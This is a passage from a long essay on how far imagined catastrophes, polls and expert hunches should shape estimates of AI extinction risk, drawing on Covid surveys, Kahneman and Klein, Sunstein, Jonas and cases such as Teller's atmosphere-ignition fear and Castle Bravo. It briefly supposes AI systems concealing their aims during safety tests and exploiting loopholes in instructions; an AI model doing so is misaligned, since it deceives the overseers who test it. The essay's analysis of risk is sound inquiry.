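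Interference could explain why the old were less afraid, since they had more other troubles to remember. The surveys contain some support for this. People who had been through poverty, military service, a dangerous job or the serious illness or early death of a loved one were more optimistic. Having had all four hardships rather than none lowered estimates as much as 17,000 fewer Covid deaths in the respondent's state would have, which is more deaths than any state in the data had recorded at its peak. But people who had been in hospital in the past year for something other than Covid were more pessimistic. They put the death rate for others at 11.8%, while everyone else put it at 7.9%. People who had caught Covid and survived it were also more pessimistic.

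At the start of the survey, respondents also guessed how many Americans have red hair. The third with the highest guesses put Covid's death rate at 12.2%, compared with 7.0% for the third with the lowest. Fear of the virus can't explain why someone overestimates the number of redheads. Bordalo and colleagues think some people rely more on whatever comes to mind when a question asks about something rare, whether or not it is dangerous. A high estimate of a catastrophe's probability could therefore come from a general habit of giving high estimates for rare things.

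Because the researchers had run the Covid surveys before they built the model, they tested it again in May 2023 with an experiment on 3,000 people. They randomly assigned participants to recall a case of identity theft, a period of financial trouble, the loss of a loved one to illness, or, in the control group, nothing in particular. Participants then estimated their chance of suffering significantly from a major cyberattack within five years. The identity theft and financial trouble groups gave estimates about 0.15 standard deviations higher than the control group's. Being assigned to recall a bereavement made no clear difference overall, but it raised the estimates of people who thought losing a loved one was fairly similar to a cyberattack.

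People were assigned to groups at random, so the groups faced the same real danger on average. A reminder about old debts therefore changed people's estimates without telling them anything about hackers. But the effect was small, and the evidence for interference was weaker than the evidence for similarity. Across the whole sample, the apparent interference could easily have been chance. It was clear only among people who had also given high guesses for the number of snowy American cities, a question that served the same purpose as the one about red hair. In the Covid data, the measured experiences and traits together accounted for only about 13% of the variation in people's estimates.

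The paper's model implies that people overestimate an event only if its true probability is below a certain level, and underestimate it if its probability is higher. When an event is rare, they have few real cases to forget, so similar memories push their estimate up, but when it is common, they forget many real cases, which pulls their estimate down. A critic who argues that AI extinction must be improbable because people overestimate improbable events has therefore assumed the conclusion, since one must already have some idea of how likely the event is to know which way the error goes.

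The model also fits AI extinction less well than it fits Covid. With no statistic or real case to recall, everyone relies on things that seem similar. One person might think of a film about killer robots or the arrival of a stronger rival at work, and another of the many technologies that people feared and that turned out to be safe. Memories of false alarms may work like old people's past hardships, making a new danger hard to imagine whether or not it is real. The longest-serving researchers in the Grace survey were somewhat less worried than the rest. They may have judged the risk more accurately, or they may have seen so many disappointing machines that a dangerous one no longer came to mind. Nobody has measured researchers' memories in a way that could show which explanation is right.

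Imagination can also improve people's judgement when it is tied to facts. *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*, an article from the psychology laboratory MCAB Lab, describes a 2021 study which found that combining facts about the pandemic with imagined consequences improved people's perception of its risks. A more vivid picture of the disease might have corrected the old people's estimates in the Covid surveys. There are no figures for AI extinction comparable to those for Covid, so nobody can tell whether a similar exercise has made an estimate more accurate or only higher.

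### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on his book with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may interpret human values well because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

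Kestin and Soares report that the median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. This overstates the effect, because each answer covered a wide range and most people (61%) didn't change theirs. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each band, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change, in percentage points |
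|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, so it is weak evidence. Otherwise, the less people had heard beforehand, the more likely they were to raise their estimates. We would expect this if newcomers were learning something, since people who already knew the arguments had less to learn, but also if newcomers had just pictured the catastrophe in detail for the first time.

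The rise in people's confidence doesn't show that good arguments persuaded them. The share who were very or completely confident in their answers rose from 17% to 28%, and people who raised their probability also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that people had updated their beliefs. On Koehler's account, though, spending an hour treating a hypothesis as true would make people more confident in it even if they had heard no good arguments.

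A control group could have helped separate these explanations. Its members could have answered the survey twice without hearing a talk, or heard an equally vivid talk that made no serious argument. AI Impacts tried something similar by including a fake argument in its survey. It presented this as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but the argument's only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. The fake argument was among the least effective at raising people's estimates. But people rated it the third most compelling of the 11 arguments, which suggests that their ratings of an argument are a poor guide to whether it persuaded them.

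The Harvard audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Half of those who answered twice may have come with some sympathy for the speaker, since the group's median estimate beforehand was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in the Grace survey. They had to answer on the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which could have raised their estimates for good reason as well as through the bias that Koriat and colleagues proposed. Some may have felt obliged to give a higher figure after listening to Soares for an hour. He also had an interest in the result, as the speaker and a co-author of the study.

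Before the talk, people who had read or heard a great deal about the danger gave much the same probabilities as people who had heard little. If repeated exposure steadily inflated people's estimates, those who had heard more should have given higher ones. This is only weak evidence, because newcomers who choose to spend an evening at such a talk are probably more worried than most newcomers.

### Percentages and odds

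Changing how researchers asked the question changed people's answers far more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters debated and forecast threats to humanity. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

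In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample ten examples of events with known chances, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked for their own estimates in the form "1-in-X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI. The first figure is 750,000 times smaller than 5%.

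A few examples don't change anyone's view of the future that much. More likely, many people had no number in mind and wanted to say something like "possible, but very unlikely". They might express that as 1% or 5% on a scale from 0 to 100, but as one in several million after reading about lightning and newborn presidents. An earlier poll by Rethink Priorities fits this explanation. Americans' most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, although the median was around 15%. Many of those who answered "1%" may have meant "hardly any chance".

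The institute introduced the odds format and the examples together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. A further experiment could show people the same rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, or ask for odds after giving only common events as examples. AI Impacts found that a much smaller change in format made a difference. People gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons than when they typed a number or moved a slider, perhaps because buttons marked "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made a low figure seem acceptable.

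The 1 in 15 million figure is hard to defend, though sceptics may be tempted to treat it as what people really believe and the 5% as an illusion. It makes human extinction by 2100 less likely than a particular newborn becoming president. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, whereas a typical mammal species lasts about a million. People are more numerous and widespread than other mammals, which should protect them from many natural dangers, but the figure also has to cover nuclear war and engineered diseases. The percentage format probably makes some people's answers too high, and the odds format with those examples probably makes some people's too low.

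The instability goes beyond this survey. Morris (2023), writing with the institute in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, notes that people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight once someone asks about them. On this view, a survey can't just record the probability someone already had in mind, because asking about the event changes how they think about it. Someone might go years without considering extinction, as if its chance were zero, and then answer "5%" when a pollster asks.

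It isn't clear how far this applies to people who study AI. They may have settled views before anyone surveys them, and superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities than most college graduates do. Both points suggest a smaller effect, but an effect smaller than a factor of 750,000 could still be very large. If asking for odds lowered the AI researchers' median a hundredfold, it would go from 5% to 0.05%. The Grace survey let participants enter any number, which avoids the problem of ready-made ranges but doesn't show what odds they would have given. Until somebody asks researchers for both percentages and odds, a critic can reasonably doubt that everyone who answered 5% meant one in 20.

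Morris describes plans to test whether skilled forecasters can judge tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the true chances are known. Another plan was to ask for comparisons instead of numbers, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. People can check their own estimates the same way. Somebody who has settled on 5% can ask whether they think extinction is about as likely as tossing four heads in a row (roughly 6%). If that seems absurd, they can look for a less likely event that seems about right. They can then repeat this from the other direction, starting with a very unlikely event and working upwards. If the two attempts give very different answers, their estimate should be the whole range between them.

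### The size of the correction

Covid is the only case here with a good estimate of the true probability, so one could try using its errors to correct for the effect of imagination. The typical respondent overstated the odds of death for the general population about fivefold. If Evan Hubinger's 10% for an AI catastrophe were overstated by as much, the corrected figure would be about 2%. Young people overstated the odds of their own death about 200-fold, and correcting for that would reduce his 10% to roughly 0.05%. But old people understated theirs about fivefold, and correcting for that would raise his 10% to about 35%.

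There is no good reason to prefer any of these three answers. Hubinger works on AI and has presumably spent years on the arguments, so his error might differ in size or direction from that of a member of the public guessing about a new virus. A critic who wants to lower his estimate on the grounds that imagination inflated it has to explain why Hubinger resembles the young respondents more than the old ones. That explanation would need to rest on something other than the psychology of imagination, such as the record of similar fears or a weak step in the argument for catastrophe.

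## Decide how much an intuition counts as evidence

Evan Hubinger's 10% could be right even if it came entirely from imagining a catastrophe, though according to the dismissal, everyone else should then disregard it. True ideas sometimes have strange origins. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing by the fire, when he saw a snake seize its own tail. The dream was no reason for other chemists to believe him, but they could test the idea. If benzene is a symmetrical ring, replacing any one of its six hydrogen atoms with chlorine should give the same compound, and chemists only ever found one compound of that kind.

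Rejecting the ring because it came from a dream would have been the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of judging a claim's truth by its origin. People make the same mistake if they reject the argument about unintended aims because it resembles the plot of a film.

A similar argument, which philosophers call a debunking argument, is sound, however. If people would come to hold a belief whether or not it was true, their belief gives nobody else a reason to share it. In the same way, a cook should ignore an oven thermometer that has stuck at 180°C, because it would show 180 at any temperature.

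The cook still has no reason to think the oven is cold. If she ignores the thermometer, she is back to whatever she would have guessed without it, perhaps from how long the oven has been on. If Hubinger would have been just as frightened of a harmless technology, we should ignore his 10% and look at other evidence, such as how AI systems behave. That doesn't mean the risk is small, and a critic who goes straight from "they imagined it" to "it won't happen" hasn't considered the other evidence.

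Most sources of belief fall between a stuck thermometer and a working one. We can compare them by their *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a dog barks on 90% of nights when there is a burglar in the garden and on 30% of other nights. Its barking has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it is evidence of a burglar, even though the owner will usually find a fox. The stuck thermometer has a ratio of 1. To justify disregarding the fear of AI, a critic has to show that its ratio is also close to 1, and showing that imagination played a part is not enough.

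The critic does have some evidence for this, both from the experiments on elections and illness and from a treatment for phobias discussed in *The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination* (Rivadulla-Duró, 2025). Therapists ask people who fear dogs to picture meeting one that doesn't bite, and the fear tends to fade, even though the patients have learned nothing new about dogs and know they are only imagining. Rivadulla-Duró argues that memory handles mental images much as it handles real perceptions. If so, imagination can change how dangerous something feels without any evidence, but it can lower the sense of danger as well as raise it.

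### When to trust an expert's hunch

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition is often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to work out when people should trust intuition. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accepted the economist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which something about a situation brings back what a person has learned from similar ones.

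People can have this skill without being able to explain it. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a set of warning signs, some of them not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A doctor who ignored the nurses because they couldn't state their reasons would have made a serious mistake.

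Kahneman and Klein conclude that people develop intuitive skill only in an environment regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen next, and only after plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters can learn to sense that a building is about to collapse, because there are probably early signs of a collapse and they soon find out whether they were right. But Kahneman and Klein call long-term political forecasting a "zero-validity" environment, citing a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did.

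Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. One early 20th-century physician often had hunches that patients were about to develop typhoid, and he was often right. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was probably giving them the disease.

Nobody meets these conditions for human extinction, because nobody has ever had feedback on a prediction of it. This applies both to Hubinger and to people who dismiss the risk. Yann LeCun has had decades of feedback on which designs for neural networks work, and Jensen Huang on which chips sell, but neither has had any on whether a technology will end humanity. Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals are often skilled at one part of their job and not at another that looks similar. For example, an auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting fraud.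 They also found confidence to be a poor guide to accuracy, so sounding sure should not earn extra weight for Huang's 0% or for Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone will die.

Still, AI researchers may have good intuitions about parts of the question. Someone who has trained hundreds of systems, and seen which of them found loopholes in their instructions, may sense that a new one will too. Kahneman and Klein also say that a mark of real expertise is the ability to notice when something doesn't fit any familiar pattern. If an experienced researcher says that a new model is behaving in a way she has never seen before, other people should probably listen. But if she adds that this behaviour will lead to extinction, she is making a kind of judgement she has had no chance to practise.

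Kahneman and Klein consider unskilled intuition less trustworthy than skilled intuition, but not always wrong. They come closer to dismissing long-term political forecasts entirely. If the same holds for forecasts of extinction risk from AI, researchers and newspaper readers are equally bad at judging the whole risk by feel, and we can learn little from either group's estimates. It would make more sense to ask researchers about things they have had practice in judging, and to reach the rest by argument.

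### What imagining a scenario can show

Philosophers who study how we know what is possible (the epistemology of modality) have asked whether we can learn anything by imagining. Rivadulla-Duró gives two cases from this literature. Someone standing at a river may picture crossing it and decide that it's possible, and someone buying a sofa may mentally rotate it to see if it will fit through a door. She reports a common view that imagination can occasionally give us knowledge if we are skilled at keeping it in line with reality. The buyer, for example, can learn whether the sofa will fit only if the one he imagines stays as rigid as the real one.

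People can easily imagine an AI catastrophe while ignoring the practical limits on it. A person can picture a headline announcing that mathematicians have found the largest prime number, even though Euclid proved more than 2,000 years ago that there isn't one. Someone who imagines "AI kills everyone" may likewise be picturing only a headline until someone explains how the system would do it. For example, a scenario in which AI systems simply stop needing people for energy, chips and repair leaves out how they would overcome that dependence.

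A scenario that fits what we know is more useful. It can refute the claim that an event is impossible by showing one workable route to it. It also suggests a mechanism that people can check. A homeowner who imagines a burglar climbing in through the kitchen window may realise that she doesn't know if the window locks. Similarly, if someone imagines an AI system concealing its aims during safety tests, researchers can look for that behaviour in existing systems.

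However, the homeowner can't learn how many burglars there are, or how many nights pass without a break-in, by imagining the burglar. She could think of ten more ways into the house without making a burglary more likely. This is the main limit on what imagination can contribute to an estimate, even when the scenario is realistic in every detail.

Andrew Ng's failure to imagine how AI could cause extinction is evidence of safety only to the extent that he would have thought of a way if one existed. He knows a lot about machine learning, but a way might involve biology or the power grid, where he has no special knowledge.

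Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem. Before a team commits to a plan, its members imagine that the plan has ended in disaster and spend two minutes writing down why. The method relies on a finding that people think of more criticisms when they treat an outcome as certain. Koehler's review suggests that treating an outcome as certain may also make it seem more likely. Someone using a premortem to think about AI could therefore keep the list of reasons and ignore any change in how likely the disaster feels.

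### Jonas and Anders on fear

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that modern technology had given human actions such distant and lasting effects that ethics needed a new rule. *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas' works* (2004) quotes a version of this rule, that people should act in ways that don't destroy the future possibility of genuine human life. To follow it, people have to know what they might lose, and Jonas believed that we notice the value of something only when it is under threat. He therefore proposed a "heuristics of fear", in which people deliberately imagine a distant harm to find out what they want to protect.

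This is a way of discovering values and has little to do with probability. Someone who imagines machines running the world might realise that she cares about people governing themselves as well as surviving. She would then count a permanent loss of control as a catastrophe even if nobody died, but she would have no new reason to expect it.

Jonas also defended people whose warnings don't come true. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* quotes him: "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming." He thought it unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards. He was right that a successful warning can look like a false alarm. But if a prophet explains every escape from disaster by saying that people listened, no outcome could show that he was wrong. Before crediting a warning, we need separate evidence that people acted on it and would otherwise have come to harm.

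Günther Anders, a German philosopher who campaigned against nuclear weapons, believed that people couldn't fully imagine the dangers they had created. In *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956), he wrote that we have scruples about murdering one man, fewer about shooting a hundred and none about bombing a city out of existence. He concluded that our fear is "by far too small". In a passage quoted in The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024), he called modern people "inverted Utopians" because we can't imagine what we are making, while ordinary utopians can't make what they imagine. If he was right, we imagine the danger as smaller than it is, and critics are wrong to say that imagination exaggerates it.

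But Anders's examples concern the size of a harm rather than its likelihood. Someone can fail to grasp what eight billion deaths would mean and still judge their probability correctly. He was also writing about a weapon that already existed. To apply his argument to AI, one needs evidence that companies are building something comparably dangerous, and our inability to imagine the harm isn't evidence of that.

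He does give us a reason to be careful about the calm of people who build AI. In a 1957 essay, excerpted on the website Aphelis, he wrote that those who control the bomb can't imagine its effects any better than the rest of us. He also thought the division of labour kept specialists from seeing what their work added up to. An engineer who improves one part of a model might feel no alarm for this reason, or because there is nothing to be alarmed about.

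### Sunstein's case against worst-case thinking

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made an influential case against letting frightening possibilities guide decisions. His 2005 book *Laws of Fear* criticises the precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires governments to regulate an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to cause significant harm. In an earlier version of the argument, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002), he objects that this principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option creates some risk. A ban on genetically modified crops might prevent an unknown harm but deprive poor people of cheap food. Similarly, a ban on advanced AI might prevent a catastrophe or the discovery of drugs that would have saved millions of lives, so we can't decide whether to impose one by considering only what is possible.

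Sunstein thinks the principle seems to offer guidance because people notice only some of the risks. Sunstein (2005), in *Behind the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of the book, gives five reasons for this:

- They pay attention to dangers that come easily to mind.
- They focus on the worst case, however improbable it is.
- They dislike losing what they already have.
- They trust nature more than human inventions.
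- They forget that precautions can have dangers of their own.

The second of these, which he calls probability neglect, matters most here. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he cites experiments involving electric shocks and arsenic as evidence that people tend to ignore how small a risk is when it arouses strong emotions. Someone horrified by the idea of extinction might want the same precautions whether its probability was 1% or 0.001%.

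In *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009), the sociologist Frank Furedi makes a broader complaint about a culture in which people ask what could happen instead of what is likely to. He looks at the responses to terrorism and to the millennium bug, a flaw that people feared would make computers fail at the start of 2000, and concludes that the precautions mainly made people feel more insecure. If he is right, people who worry about AI may never find any evidence reassuring, since almost nothing could prove a catastrophe impossible.

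These objections work well against someone who says any chance of extinction justifies any precaution, but less well against Hubinger. His 10% may be far too high, but he has at least asked how likely the catastrophe is, which is what Sunstein and Furedi want people to do.

The same psychology can make people too calm. Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios*, in The New Republic, explains why some people ignored official warnings before Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy. Some people believe they are especially safe, some remember earlier warnings that came to nothing, and some hate thinking about disasters. Sunstein adds that complacency can spread through a group once its members start telling one another that nothing can go badly wrong. This could happen in an AI company, or among journalists who pride themselves on not falling for hype.

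Sunstein himself doesn't dismiss the danger. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he accepts that precautions against the worst case make sense when catastrophe is possible. He later concludes in *'We simply do not know'* that strong protective measures are reasonable when nobody knows the probability of a genuine catastrophe and waiting to learn more would be unwise. He includes AI among his examples.

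But he doesn't think imagining a catastrophe is enough to justify such measures. He describes a society that faces up to 1,000 potential catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many lesser dangers, some of which have a 90% chance of happening. If it spends heavily to eliminate even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the dangers that are almost certain. He therefore stresses the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's condition that a threat must be credible before we plan for the worst. A scenario with a mechanism that people can check comes closer to meeting this condition than one without.

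In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Huw Price, also a philosopher, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk from AI. On this view, critics must show that the danger is extremely improbable, not just that the fear has poor foundations. That may be a good rule for deciding what to investigate, but it doesn't make a catastrophe any more likely. Nor does it explain why we should investigate AI before the other 999 possible catastrophes on Sunstein's list.

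### Fiction and absurdity

In a 2007 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to people who cite films such as *The Terminator* as if they were historical cases. We can learn about revolutions from the French Revolution because it happened. A screenwriter chooses killer robots because they make a good story, and would presumably do so whether or not real AI was dangerous. The film therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and shouldn't raise or lower anyone's estimate of the risk.

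In another essay from the same year, he wrote that people tend to find a claim absurd when it is unlike anything they know. This feeling is often a useful guide, since most bizarre claims are false, but it can fail when we understand the mechanism. An object that falls upwards sounds absurd, but anyone who knows why things fall can calculate that a helium balloon will rise, and should trust the calculation over the feeling.

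Nobody has a calculation about AI that is nearly as reliable as the one about the balloon. Yudkowsky also has an interest in persuading people to ignore their sense of absurdity, because he has spent decades defending a view that many of them find absurd. Cranks ask people to ignore that feeling too. It seems fair to treat the feeling as some evidence, but not as decisive.

### Turning an intuition into a number

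The likelihood ratio can show how much each of these intuitions should count. Suppose someone starts by thinking there is a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 49. To account for new evidence, she multiplies the odds by the evidence's likelihood ratio and converts the result back to a probability. The probabilities in the second and third columns of this table are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

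| Evidence | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vivid fear | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 | 2.6% |
| A feeling of absurdity | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.5% |
| A specialist's unexpected alarm | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 9% |

Suppose 200 of 10,000 new technologies are dangerous. If 90% of the dangerous ones and 70% of the harmless ones arouse a vivid fear, people will fear 180 dangerous technologies and 6,860 harmless ones. Only 180 of the 7,040 technologies they fear, or about 2.6%, are dangerous. Harmless technologies arouse the fear so often that it hardly helps to pick out the dangerous ones.

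On these numbers, the dismissal is nearly right about vivid fear, which moves the estimate by only about half a percentage point. But a feeling of absurdity moves it about as far in the other direction. Someone who had both feelings and treated them as separate evidence would end up at 1.9%, almost exactly where she started.

To justify the figures for fear, one would need a list of technologies chosen without regard to whether people feared them, and then count how many of the dangerous ones and how many of the harmless ones had frightened people. The same list could provide figures for absurdity. Someone who thinks real dangers rarely seem absurd might use 0.3 and 0.9 instead of 0.6 and 0.8, which would lower the estimate to about 0.7%. But if she started at 2% because the idea sounded far-fetched, she has already counted its absurdity and shouldn't count it again.

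The specialist's alarm makes a much bigger difference because such alarm would be unusual if the technology were harmless. Price describes how, in January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and his fellow engineers argued for hours that it was too dangerous to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in freezing weather. They worked for Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Managers overruled them, the seals failed, and all seven crew members died. If the engineers had objected to every launch, NASA would have learned very little from their alarm. It deserved far more weight because they objected to this launch in particular, for a reason connected with the parts they had designed. However, the case doesn't show how often such alarms are right, since we remember it because of the disaster.

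An expert's alarm is stronger evidence when it is unexpected. Yudkowsky has warned about AI for about two decades, so he would almost certainly be warning about it this year whether or not the danger was real. His arguments may be good, but his continued alarm has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Geoffrey Hinton's alarm was less expected, because he worked on neural networks for decades before he began to warn the public in 2023.

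How we came to hear of the specialist also matters. If each of 1,000 specialists has a 10% chance of becoming alarmed about a harmless technology, about 100 of them will be alarmed, and a journalist can easily find one to interview. The ratio of 5 applies only to a specialist we chose before knowing what she thought. If a second specialist became alarmed independently, the estimate would rise from 9% to about 34%. But if the first had persuaded the second, or both had read the same book, the second alarm would add much less.

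Anyone who raises their estimate when a specialist is alarmed should also lower it when one is calm. If a specialist has a 50% chance of being alarmed when the danger is real and a 10% chance when it isn't, the chances of being calm are 50% and 90%. Learning that this specialist is calm should then reduce a 2% estimate of the danger to about 1.1%. LeCun's lack of concern is therefore also evidence, although he has expressed it for so long that we learn little from hearing it again.

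Sunstein would question the 2%. He asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and implies that nobody has any basis for choosing. He accepts that we can infer subjective probabilities from people's decisions. But we can also infer them from what his two Labradors decide to do about a strange noise, and that doesn't mean the dogs know how dangerous the noise is.

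The calculation doesn't resolve this objection, because it shows only how far to move from a starting point. If three people gave a specialist's alarm the same weight, it could raise one person's estimate from 2% to 9%, another's from 0.01% to 0.05%, and the third's from 20% to 56%. They would still disagree about whether AI is likely to kill them. To choose between their starting points, they would need to know how often comparable fears have come true.

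## Find comparison cases among past technological fears

A *base rate* is how often an event happened in a reference class, so to get one for AI, a forecaster has to assemble the class. If she lists the alarms that come to mind, most will be famous ones, remembered because they were spectacularly wrong or because people ignored them and died. She would do better to write down a rule first, such as "any technology that a specialist publicly said could kill most of humanity", and then include every case that fits, even those that weaken her argument. She also has to record how each case turned out, which is hard because few old fears simply came true or failed to.

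### Alarms and reassurances

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever governments did. Famines killed millions that decade, including in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, but far fewer than he predicted. New varieties of wheat and rice had raised harvests. Ehrlich's warning wasn't the reason, because plant breeders had worked on the wheat since the 1940s and Indian farmers were already sowing it when his book came out. James Lewis includes the population bomb in his list of failed alarms, but the rule above would exclude it because Ehrlich feared population growth, and a technology helped prevent the deaths he predicted.

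Other fears haven't come true because nobody has built the feared technology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler warned that self-copying machines the size of bacteria could outcompete living things and destroy the biosphere within days. No one has made such a machine, and Drexler later argued that manufacturers wouldn't need one. This case counts as a failure when measuring how often alarming predictions come true on time. But it provides no evidence about how often a feared technology kills everyone once it exists, so a sceptic shouldn't count it as a danger that humanity has survived.

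Experts have also been wrong in the other direction. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times* and soon afterwards realised that if an atom released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction could keep itself going. He didn't know which element would do this. German chemists split uranium in 1938, and in 1942 Szilard, Enrico Fermi and their colleagues ran the first chain reaction in Chicago.

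Rutherford was right that the method he knew, firing particles at nuclei, used far more energy than it released. But he wrongly assumed that nobody would find another method. Someone who knows exactly why today's AI systems couldn't overpower humanity may be making the same mistake if they assume that later systems couldn't either. Like the *Challenger* launch, though, this case is a famous error, so it doesn't show how often experts are wrong.

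Y2K is harder to classify. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and the failures that followed were mostly small, although the United States lost the use of some spy satellites for several hours. Countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, which suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary. However, programmers had found and fixed real faults, and countries that started late could install software that others had already repaired. Frank Furedi treats the episode as needless alarm, but nobody can know what would have happened without the repairs.

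Biologists could do something like that with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments because they might create new diseases. Berg had already put off his own plan to insert genes from a tumour virus into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, researchers agreed to resume most of the work under rules that matched the safety measures to the estimated danger. The American authorities issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years. No epidemic followed, even with the weaker precautions, which is good evidence that the original fear was exaggerated.

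### A fear that became a calculation

While working on the American atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller calculated that the explosion might be hot enough to start runaway nuclear fusion in the air. He took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, head of the project's theoretical division, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later called the possibility "the ultimate catastrophe" and said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk it, in remarks quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

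Bethe and others soon found reasons why it couldn't happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller explained the reasons in a secret report in August 1946, a year after the first explosions. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy, which heats the surrounding air and may cause more collisions. But very hot air also loses energy, because its electrons emit radiation that escapes through the cooler air beyond. The reaction can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot air loses it.

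Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed, for example, that any two nuclei that touched would react. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, and at a little over 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and one that could would also have set off another process that drained energy from the electrons. The physicists still admitted that their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, and called for more work on it.

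In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calculated what it would take for a bomb to start a runaway fusion reaction in the oceans. The oceans would need 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever tested yielded about 50 megatons.

Teller's fear began as an imagined catastrophe, so by the reasoning used to dismiss AI risk, other physicists should have disregarded it. They checked it instead and found it was wrong. They could check it because they knew which two quantities to compare. Nobody knows of two such quantities for AI, so the fear of AI is at the same stage as Teller's before Bethe examined it. Teller's mistake doesn't show that a calculation about AI would be equally reassuring.

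Nuclear physicists' calculations weren't always right, either. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives its predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and its actual yield as 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that only 40% of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6. The designers had expected the rest, lithium-7, to contribute very little, but neutrons broke it up and it fed the explosion. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) describes worldwide outrage and pressure to ban such tests.

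Bravo's yield was more than twice the prediction, a bigger error than the smallest margin in the 1946 report would have covered. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the report assumed the worst wherever data were lacking, whereas Bravo's designers tried to predict the most likely yield. But Bravo shows that competent people, working in a mature science with lives at stake, can leave out the process that matters most.

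### Ten, fifty or five hundred feared technologies

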